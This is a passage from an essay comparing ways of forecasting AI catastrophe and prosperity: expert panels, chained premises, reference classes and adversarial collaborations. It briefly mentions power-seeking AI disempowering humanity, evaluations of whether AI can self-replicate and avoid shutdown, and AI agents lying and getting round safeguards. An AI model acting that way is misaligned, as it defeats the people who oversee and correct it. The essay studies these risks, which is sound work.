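| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
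| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the panel give similar chances, 14% and 10%, that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The panel thought tempting but misaligned systems were twice as likely as he did, but much less likely to do serious harm. They disagree more about what would happen after such damage. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that the problem would grow until people lost control, while the panel gives 5%.

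The sixth premise adds another factor of more than two. Carlsmith considers it largely an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% would raise the product of the medians only to 0.5%.

Good Judgment also asked the panel about AGI. The panel gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would escape control with catastrophic results by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is hard to compare with the 1% because it covers another 130 years and any route by which AGI could escape control, including routes in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false. AGI is also a different threshold from the one in his first premise, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Carlsmith notes that the 40% and the 80% are compatible, but wonders whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

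The results changed his view only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, superforecasters have no proven record on questions this distant, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepts that he still has to lower his estimate somewhat, because high numbers from the panel would have made him more confident. He also suspects that good forecasters are especially skilled at weighing considerations, which may not show in their written reasons.

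### Why medians don't multiply

The panel's median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% its members gave for all six together. This gap could come from the multiple-stage fallacy, but it can also appear when every forecaster's estimates are consistent.

Suppose three people estimate the probability of each step in a two-step argument. Ann gives the steps 20% and 80%, Ben gives them 80% and 20%, and Cara gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's estimates gives totals of 16%, 16% and 1%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. Nobody has made a mistake, but the 4% combines Ann's estimate for the first step with Ben's for the second, so it isn't any one person's total.

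Checking for bias would require comparing the product of each forecaster's step probabilities with the same forecaster's direct estimate of the overall probability. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether the two differed, and in which direction. Even honest answers would be limited evidence of bias, because a difference would not show which figure is wrong, and a forecaster whose figures agree may have calculated the overall estimate by multiplying the steps.

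Answers from the report's earlier reviewers suggest that people often multiply their probabilities for the premises to estimate the overall risk. Twelve reviewers filled in a similar survey, and nine gave a probability for every premise and for the overall risk by 2070.

| Reviewer | Answers to premises 1–6 (%) | Product | Stated overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 65% |
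| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

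For eight of the nine, the overall figure is within a percentage point of the product, which is probably closer than independent guesses would be. Only Kokotajlo's is clearly different, at 21 points higher. He listed the multiple-stage fallacy among his objections to the report. He may have been correcting for that bias, or allowing for routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

In this group, multiplying the medians produces the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. The medians of the six premises multiply to 9.6%, while the median of the nine products is 3.5%. So the superforecasters' gap between 0.2% and 1% is poor evidence that splitting the argument lowered their estimates.

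### Reviewers who share an outlook

A blogger who believes that multiplying probabilities gives systematically low answers found mostly positive correlations between the reviewers' answers to different premises, so reviewers who rated one premise as likely tended to rate others as likely too. The blogger suggested that a few general beliefs caused this. For instance, someone who expects sudden jumps in ability will tend to think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover is easy.

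The blogger advised putting almost no trust in the result. There were only about a dozen reviewers, the analysis left one out, and Soares had given combined figures that the blogger had to spread over several premises. The correlations also vary widely between pairs of premises. Among the nine reviewers in the table, the correlation between the third and fifth premises is 0.93, or 0.79 without Thorstad's extreme answers. These figures use log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. The correlation between the first and fourth premises is about −0.2.

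A correlation between people's answers is also different from a correlation between events. Suppose an optimist gives every premise 20%, a pessimist gives every premise 80%, and both believe the events are independent. Their answers to any one premise correlate perfectly with their answers to any other, even though neither thinks the events are correlated. A panel might also agree on every number while believing that the events are correlated because they all depend on a single cause.

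Correlated answers matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust. That reader is therefore in the same position as the earlier estimator, who was undecided between two views of AI.

| Way of combining the nine reviewers | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Median of the nine products | 3.5% |
| Product of the six average answers | 5.6% |
| Product of the six median answers | 9.6% |
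| Average of the nine products | 11.2% |

Someone who thinks each of the nine forecasters is equally likely to be right should use the 11.2% figure, which is twice the result of averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three quarters of the 11.2%, so it depends heavily on their estimates.

The same reader should also change whom to trust as events unfold. On average, the nine reviewers give the last three premises a 30% chance of all coming true if the first three do. But if the first three did come true, the reviewers who had expected them would deserve more weight, and the figure would rise to 46%. The blogger thinks people find this adjustment especially hard because they have to trust a view whose predictions have come true without understanding why they did. For example, an investor who has lost money betting against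 the market three days in a row should hesitate on the fourth, even with a new and unrelated reason for the bet.

A commenter tried to show how often such estimates go wrong by giving a forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, falling to 50% by the sixth. The commenter multiplied these chances to get an 8% chance of getting the whole model right. This repeats the mistake under discussion by treating the steps as independent, when a forecaster who avoids underestimating one step is probably more likely to avoid underestimating the next.

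### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

Researchers can ask forecasters which events would change their minds, rather than list steps that must all happen. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees then named earlier events that would shift that estimate, and said by how much. Each event only has to make extinction more or less likely, so the method avoids Christiano's objection that the ten-step checklist treated helpful conditions as necessary ones.

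*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, ranks events by their value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether an event happens. In one example, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. The forecaster's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average 25%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. The question is valuable because the two estimates are far apart, but it is still worth only 5 to 10% as much as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. An event that would greatly change the forecast but has almost no chance of happening has a low value of information, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn very little from it.

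McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters judge them. The researchers compared a selection of these with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the result was not statistically significant.

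The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. It accounted for 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, while the best of the popular questions accounted for less than 0.3%. Another informative question was whether, by 2030, AI systems somewhere would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year.

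Outscoring popular questions is easy, since people choose those questions because they are interesting in themselves. The panel had only eight members, who had to judge remote possibilities, sometimes in less than a minute. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, but people may react differently when the event happens. If Yudkowsky is right that people learn less from an imagined surprise than from a real one, the method will undervalue the events that would surprise them most.

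### Sceptics and worried experts

In 2022 the same institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. One participant later complained that their group had hardly argued.

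Rosenberg and colleagues therefore tried again in 2023 with fewer people and more time. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. They read background material, argued online, and held about 35 moderated video calls in which pairs from opposite sides had to summarise each other's views.

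The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

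The narrow definition, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, doesn't explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

The two sides also searched for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates. The question that would bring them closest together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, settling it would narrow a gap of 23 percentage points by about one point.

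| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake's forecast barely changes either way, so a positive finding would widen the gap between the two. Nearly all the convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried after a negative one. The expected convergence also depends on whose odds of a positive finding we use. The study combines them into a single chance of 22%. With Blake's 15%, the gap would shrink by nearly two points on average. With Yael's 31.5%, it would not shrink at all, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. So the question can be expected to bring them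 together only if Yael has overestimated the chance of finding danger signs.

The groups were much closer over a longer period. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Comparing only their estimates of doom by 2100 therefore exaggerates their disagreement about whether AI is eventually dangerous and hides how much they disagree about speed.

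The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

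Commenters disagreed about how to interpret this. One said that the worried group's attitude would be a real difference in outlook only if they also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they said, it could be special pleading for an idea the group was attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it in several steps, while a sceptic can point to the record. A third replied that this may excuse the argument's length but doesn't make it more likely to be right.

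A fourth commenter noticed that the worried group's own summary began with the claim that survival "requires many things to go right", and that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this out. If so, each group saw itself as doubting a long chain, leading to catastrophe in the sceptics' case and to safety in the worried group's. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well overall, but this omission is important. The researchers also did not ask how the cruxes were correlated, so their results can't be used to predict how people would react if several warning signs appeared together.

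### Mapping the premises

Public statements can also show where opponents disagree, without the expense of bringing them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. They found 1,943 conclusions, with a median of five premises each. About three quarters of the arguments needed at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated, and a third of the causal claims were unstated.

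Pessimists used slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimists. If every premise had an 80% chance of being true, that difference would lower an argument's probability only from 29% to 27%. Many of the premises are also definitions or facts about the present, which shouldn't be multiplied in this way. The length of the pessimists' arguments is therefore a poor reason to favor the optimists.

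Koçak and colleagues then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the underlying points on which they contradicted each other.

| Share of underlying disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 38% |
| What will happen | 26% | 48% |
| Present facts | 19% | 8% |
| What is desirable | 11% | 7% |

On both subjects, people mostly agree about what AI can do today and which outcomes would be bad, but they disagree about the causal steps in between. On jobs, for example, optimists expect new occupations to replace the old ones, as in the past, while pessimists say that AI that can think will break that pattern. The prosperity essays are weakest at the same point.

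The form of an argument can mislead readers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives three arguments that people can manage the risks of AI, any one of which would be enough, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion through a single argument that needs every premise to hold. Anyone who gave every premise the same probability would favour LeCun only because of how the arguments are structured. But Yampolskiy could have offered several separate reasons for expecting failure, and some of LeCun's arguments need more than one premise to hold.

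Guests on one podcast are an unusual sample, and the unstated premises are guesses generated by language models. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which is good evidence that the extraction works. Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether the premises are true.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs tended to cluster. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in another cluster saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. This clustering is further reason to expect reviewers who doubt one of Carlsmith's premises to doubt others. The clustering was loose, however. While 43% of respondents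 thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

The least worried respondents also knew least about AI safety. Of all those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Unfamiliarity also can't fully explain the lack of worry, because the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and hardly changed their views. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme.

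None of these panels can show who is right. Their organisers chose the members, often for holding opposite views, so the median forecast reflects that choice as much as it reflects the evidence about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved in less than two years, and both they and the experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will be resolved by the end of 2030. The results will show which group made better short-range forecasts, but the groups disagree mostly about what happens later. Even if one group does clearly better, most of the gap between 0.12% and 20% will remain unexplained.

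## Using past cases instead of steps

The sceptics and worried experts who failed to persuade each other in 2023 both appealed to history. Someone who argues this way chooses a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and starts from the base rate in that set instead of estimating steps. The method has worked well for roads and railways, but for AI the base rate varies enormously with the choice of past cases.

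### Textbooks, railways and the Moon

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman set up a team to write a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and most answers were close to two years. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert knew this, yet his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, and the book took eight more years.

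Kahneman calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke. He recommends that forecasters start from the base rate and adjust it for what they know about the particular case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued more generally that people treat their problems as unique and neglect past statistics. A forecast built from the details of a plan takes the "inside view", and one built from similar cases takes the "outside view". Carlsmith's premises and *AI 2027* mostly take the inside view.

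The best evidence for the outside view comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that 8.5% of the 16,000 or so projects in his database met their original cost and time estimates. According to a book review in The Wall Street Journal, one in 200 also delivered the promised benefits. So among projects that met their cost and time estimates, about 6% (0.5 ÷ 8.5) also delivered the benefits. Chained arguments rely on conditional probabilities like this one, which comes from counting past projects.

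To forecast the cost of a new railway, planners look at how far earlier railways went over budget, then adjust their own estimate. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) says that planners who accept a 50% risk of an overrun should add 40% to the usual estimate, so a £1 billion estimate becomes £1.4 billion. Flyvbjerg's *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) argues that using such a base rate beats listing the risks one by one, because the final costs of past projects include the effects of problems nobody foresaw. The people who diagnosed the car that wouldn't start underestimated such problems when they put too little under "all other problems".

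Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 transport projects approved after the change with a government review of 50 earlier projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Britain aimed for half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. The United States, which had not adopted the method, aimed for 70%, and 53% stayed within budget.

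The two British samples contained different kinds of project, and Park could not include projects that were cancelled. Bigger budgets are also easier to stay within, so smaller overruns don't show that projects became cheaper. Individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The method corrected the average error but didn't show which projects would go wrong. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a 23.6-billion-kroner Danish rail-signalling project that missed its objectives despite using the method.

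Reference class forecasting worked as well as it did because planners had many finished projects whose original estimates they could compare with the actual costs. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) used 172 roads, 46 railways, and 34 bridges and tunnels. The estimates were also consistently too low, since promoters who want approval have a reason to understate costs. Nobody has shown that people who write chained arguments about AI err so consistently in one direction.

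Flyvbjerg warns against exempting a project because it seems unique. When people said the Apollo programme was too exceptional for comparison, NASA's leaders disagreed. They told their engineers that a $10 billion estimate assumed everything would work. The engineers raised it to $13 billion, and NASA's leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Apollo came in on budget. But the extra $7 billion was a judgement, not a calculation from past projects, and NASA's leaders believed the basic technology already existed. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, which would include human extinction and an economy that grows by 30% a year.

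### Which past cases?

Suppose a doctor wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die within ten years. Sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners all have different death rates, and there may be too few 60-year-old smokers who run marathons to calculate a reliable rate for them. The difficulty of choosing which group to use is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects most accounts of probability, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional, so that each of the doctor's three figures is the chance of death given a different fact about the patient. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure the doctor should use.

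Political forecasts have the same difficulty. In 2015 Greece looked likely to leave the euro, which no country had done before. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who suggested three classes of past cases for comparison: failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced currency conversions.

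The classes that people propose for AI differ far more.

| Past cases | What happened | Starting figure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computers | Productivity growth rose for about a decade | 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year |
| Farming and industry | Growth became roughly 60 to 280 times as fast | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |
| 100 predictions of the end of the world | All failed | About a 1% chance that the next is right |
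| Mammal species since 1500 | 1 to 2% died out | 1 to 2% chance of extinction |
| Large mammals in North America after people arrived | About 70% of genera died out | 70% chance of extinction |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | All died out | Close to 100% |

The first row comes from Aghion and Bunel's comparison with earlier technologies. The third row uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if an event has failed to happen *n* times, its chance of happening next time is 1 in *n* + 2. The number 100 is only an example.

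The last three rows all describe what happened to animals when a more capable species spread, yet their figures range from 1% to near certainty. Someone who thinks AI will mostly ignore people might choose the mammals since 1500, while someone who expects AI to compete with people for resources might choose the other human species. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about 20% of its genera of large mammals, so an optimist could argue that gradual exposure to AI would protect us. Climate change also contributed to some of these extinctions, and unlike people building AI, none of the animals had designed the species that replaced them.

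Failed predictions of human extinction also can't show that the past was safe, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. A sceptic can still use them to show that people are often too ready to believe such predictions, but should count failed predictions of abundance too. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected a 15-hour working week within a century, and people in rich countries still work about twice as long.

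The prosperity chain also has competing reference classes for jobs. After earlier waves of automation, most workers eventually found other work, but horses did not when tractors and lorries replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Whether people facing AI are more like those workers or those horses depends on whether people will still do some valuable tasks better or more cheaply than AI, which is what the base rate was supposed to help establish in the first place.

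Counting deaths from AI itself wouldn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal says the count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about these comparisons in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. The first change made growth about 280 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

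The outside view therefore does not always produce the more cautious forecast. Hanson's comparison implies faster growth than almost any economist expects, and far more than the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. But he expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, because firms copy each other's innovations, and he doubted that one AI project could suddenly overpower the rest of the world.

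Yudkowsky objected that farming and industry had both arrived while human brains stayed much the same, whereas AI could improve the design of the mind doing the work. He preferred the example of humans evolving from earlier apes, in which fairly modest changes to the brain led to a huge difference in power. Hanson answered that people should show a theory works on familiar cases before relying on it for unfamiliar ones, and that Yudkowsky had not done this for his ideas about self-improvement.

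Hanson had only two jumps in growth to reason from, and Yudkowsky had only one species. They mostly agreed on the historical facts but disagreed about which features of the past would carry over to AI. To settle that, they would have needed to know what causes growth and how intelligence improves. Hanson classed AI as another change in how the economy produces things, while Yudkowsky classed it as a new kind of mind. Choosing between these classes requires the same sort of causal argument as a chain, which at least makes the argument explicit.

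### Davidson's four classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to use several classes of past cases without letting any one of them decide the answer. He asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956, and that it had not yet produced AGI, but little else about the field. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. In the simplest version of his model, each year is one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success.

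Laplace's rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year, which Davidson considers far too high. He replaces that figure with 1/*N* and uses past cases to choose *N*. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*)

Suppose the chance in the first year was 1/300. By the end of 2020 the field had failed for 64 years, so the chance for the next year had fallen only to 1/364. Failure is weak evidence here because someone who starts at 1/300 never expected quick success. The chance of failing for another 16 years is

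363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Davidson's class | Chance in the first year | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies with a high impact that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
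| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson thinks the first class is the most relevant, although he built it from 11 successes and had to allow for the failures he had left out. The conjectures have the best data, but he gives them the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He found no useful formula for combining the four, so he chose roughly 1/300 by judgement, and says a reasonable person could choose a figure three times higher or lower.

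The central estimate for 2036 also depends on what counts as an attempt. It rises from 4% to 15% if each attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems instead of a calendar year, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

These figures deliberately ignore how capable AI has become. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists this among the method's weaknesses and notes that it made the near-term estimates too high, since AI was then nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the omission now probably makes them too low. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and there is now a great deal of it. His method is still useful for answering anyone who says that decades of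 failure make AGI very unlikely, because it shows how little those decades should change a forecast that started low.

### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, praised reference classes but complained that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover almost anything. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI would arrive appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

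Kokotajlo's main worry was that the phrase "outside view" can make a claim seem better supported than it is. A person who says "on the outside view, doom is unlikely" may seem to have Flyvbjerg's kind of evidence when they only have a feeling that doom is strange. Kokotajlo suggests that people name the method they used, and call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's growth jumps and Yudkowsky's apes are both analogies. Yudkowsky himself told Kokotajlo that a reference class needs a larger sample and an especially close resemblance.

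Some readers wanted to keep the term. One found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that the first kind is better. The distinction is sensible, but a pattern drawn from two cases still has only those two cases to support it.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster could justify such a probability with past cases, a well-tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but they find none of these for AI.

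They compare it with car insurance, where changing the reference class might change the estimated risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For asteroids, theory can make up for the lack of relevant past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often a much larger one should happen and how much damage it would do. Nobody has similar equations for how companies and governments will handle AI.

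Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the limits of track records with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Both figures are for forecasters who answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score, but that is still far more than anyone makes in a lifetime. A good record on elections therefore can't show whether someone's 1% estimate for extinction should be 0.0001%.

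This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. When a commenter asked how they could know this if forecasts about extinction are so unreliable, they promised to argue the point in a later essay. That argument would need the kind of causal reasoning they had just questioned.

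Cotra replied in *Science and speculation* (May 2026) that she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but has more sympathy for their standard of evidence than most people as worried as she is. She compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are true. She expects that if governments relaxed that standard, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than thoughtful AI safety rules.

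Cotra objects that such caution takes too long. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that such caution "could get us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR found in a randomised trial that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down slightly. When METR tried to study newer tools, the experiment broke down because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on rather than risk doing their usual tasks without AI.

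Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious safety standards in time. The arguments were once purely theoretical, but scientists can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She doesn't try to defend the probabilities, but her reply raises the question of what a government should do if the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor require may arrive too late, which their standard leaves open.

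### Does the objection reach prosperity?

Narayanan and Kapoor think economic effects are more feasible to forecast, and for modest effects they are right. Statisticians measure productivity every year, earlier technologies offer some comparison, and a forecaster who is wrong about 2027 can do better in 2028. If Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year and the actual figure is 0.2, people will eventually be able to see that.

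The larger promises lack similar support from past cases. The world economy has never grown by 30% a year, medicine has never made a century's progress in a decade, and no society has had to share out income after machines took over nearly all the work. Standard growth models are better developed than any theory of AI takeover, but economists tested them on economies that ran on human labour. If the lack of a reference class is a reason to reject a 10% estimate for doom, it is also a reason to reject a 90% estimate for abundance.

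Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to treat optimistic and pessimistic forecasts differently in policy. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must meet a higher standard than those who oppose them. This argument about the burden of proof doesn't make the optimistic forecast more accurate. It also doesn't lower the standard for optimists who want something from the government, such as public money for data centres based on the growth they are predicted to bring.

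### When to start from a base rate

A base rate is a good anchor when there are many finished cases, the forecaster chose them before looking at the results, and other reasonable choices give similar answers. Forecasters can easily check the last condition by repeating the forecast with the reference class a critic would choose. Davidson's central figures differ by a factor of about three across his classes, which is still a usable range. The extinction classes give figures from 1% to nearly 100%, so anyone who quotes a single "base rate" for doom has largely determined the answer by choosing the class.

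Even when no class of past cases fits the outcome at the end of a chain, one may fit a single step. The ten-step checklist requires a huge increase in the production of chips and power, and *AI 2027* requires data centres to open on schedule. Builders have finished many factories and power stations, so there are past cases to compare with these steps. Only 8.5% of projects met their cost and time estimates, so a writer who assumes that everything will open on time should explain why AI companies will do so much better.

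The base rate for a step also has to fit its place in the chain. If AI is already designing factories and running robots by that step, builders may work much faster than they did in the past. Flyvbjerg's records cover construction without that help, so they are a better guide to the first data centres in the story than to those built after AI has begun to speed up the economy.

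## How chained forecasts have fared so far

As of December 2026, events have tested the early steps of several chains but none of the endings. AI's abilities have mostly grown faster than forecasters expected, but the economic gains that the prosperity chain depends on are still hard to find in the statistics.

### The authors grade *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own story's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the story, where 100% means that reality kept up and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The average across categories was about 65%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they didn't want one subject to count for so much. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%.

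| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score rose 2.5 points from its starting level of 72%, compared with a 13-point rise in the story. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

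Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% to push back the story's dates. From publication in April 2025, the story takes about 21 months to reach the start of 2027 and 32 months to reach superintelligence. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation can postpone the ending but can't rule it out, because it assumes that every later step will follow as described. An error in a later step wouldn't lower the 65% figure until that step was due to happen.

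They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations, bungled tasks in practice, and were more useful to programmers than to the general public. Some of these predictions were easy. The passage on how a company trains its model to follow a written list of principles was already true when the story came out, as the authors admit.

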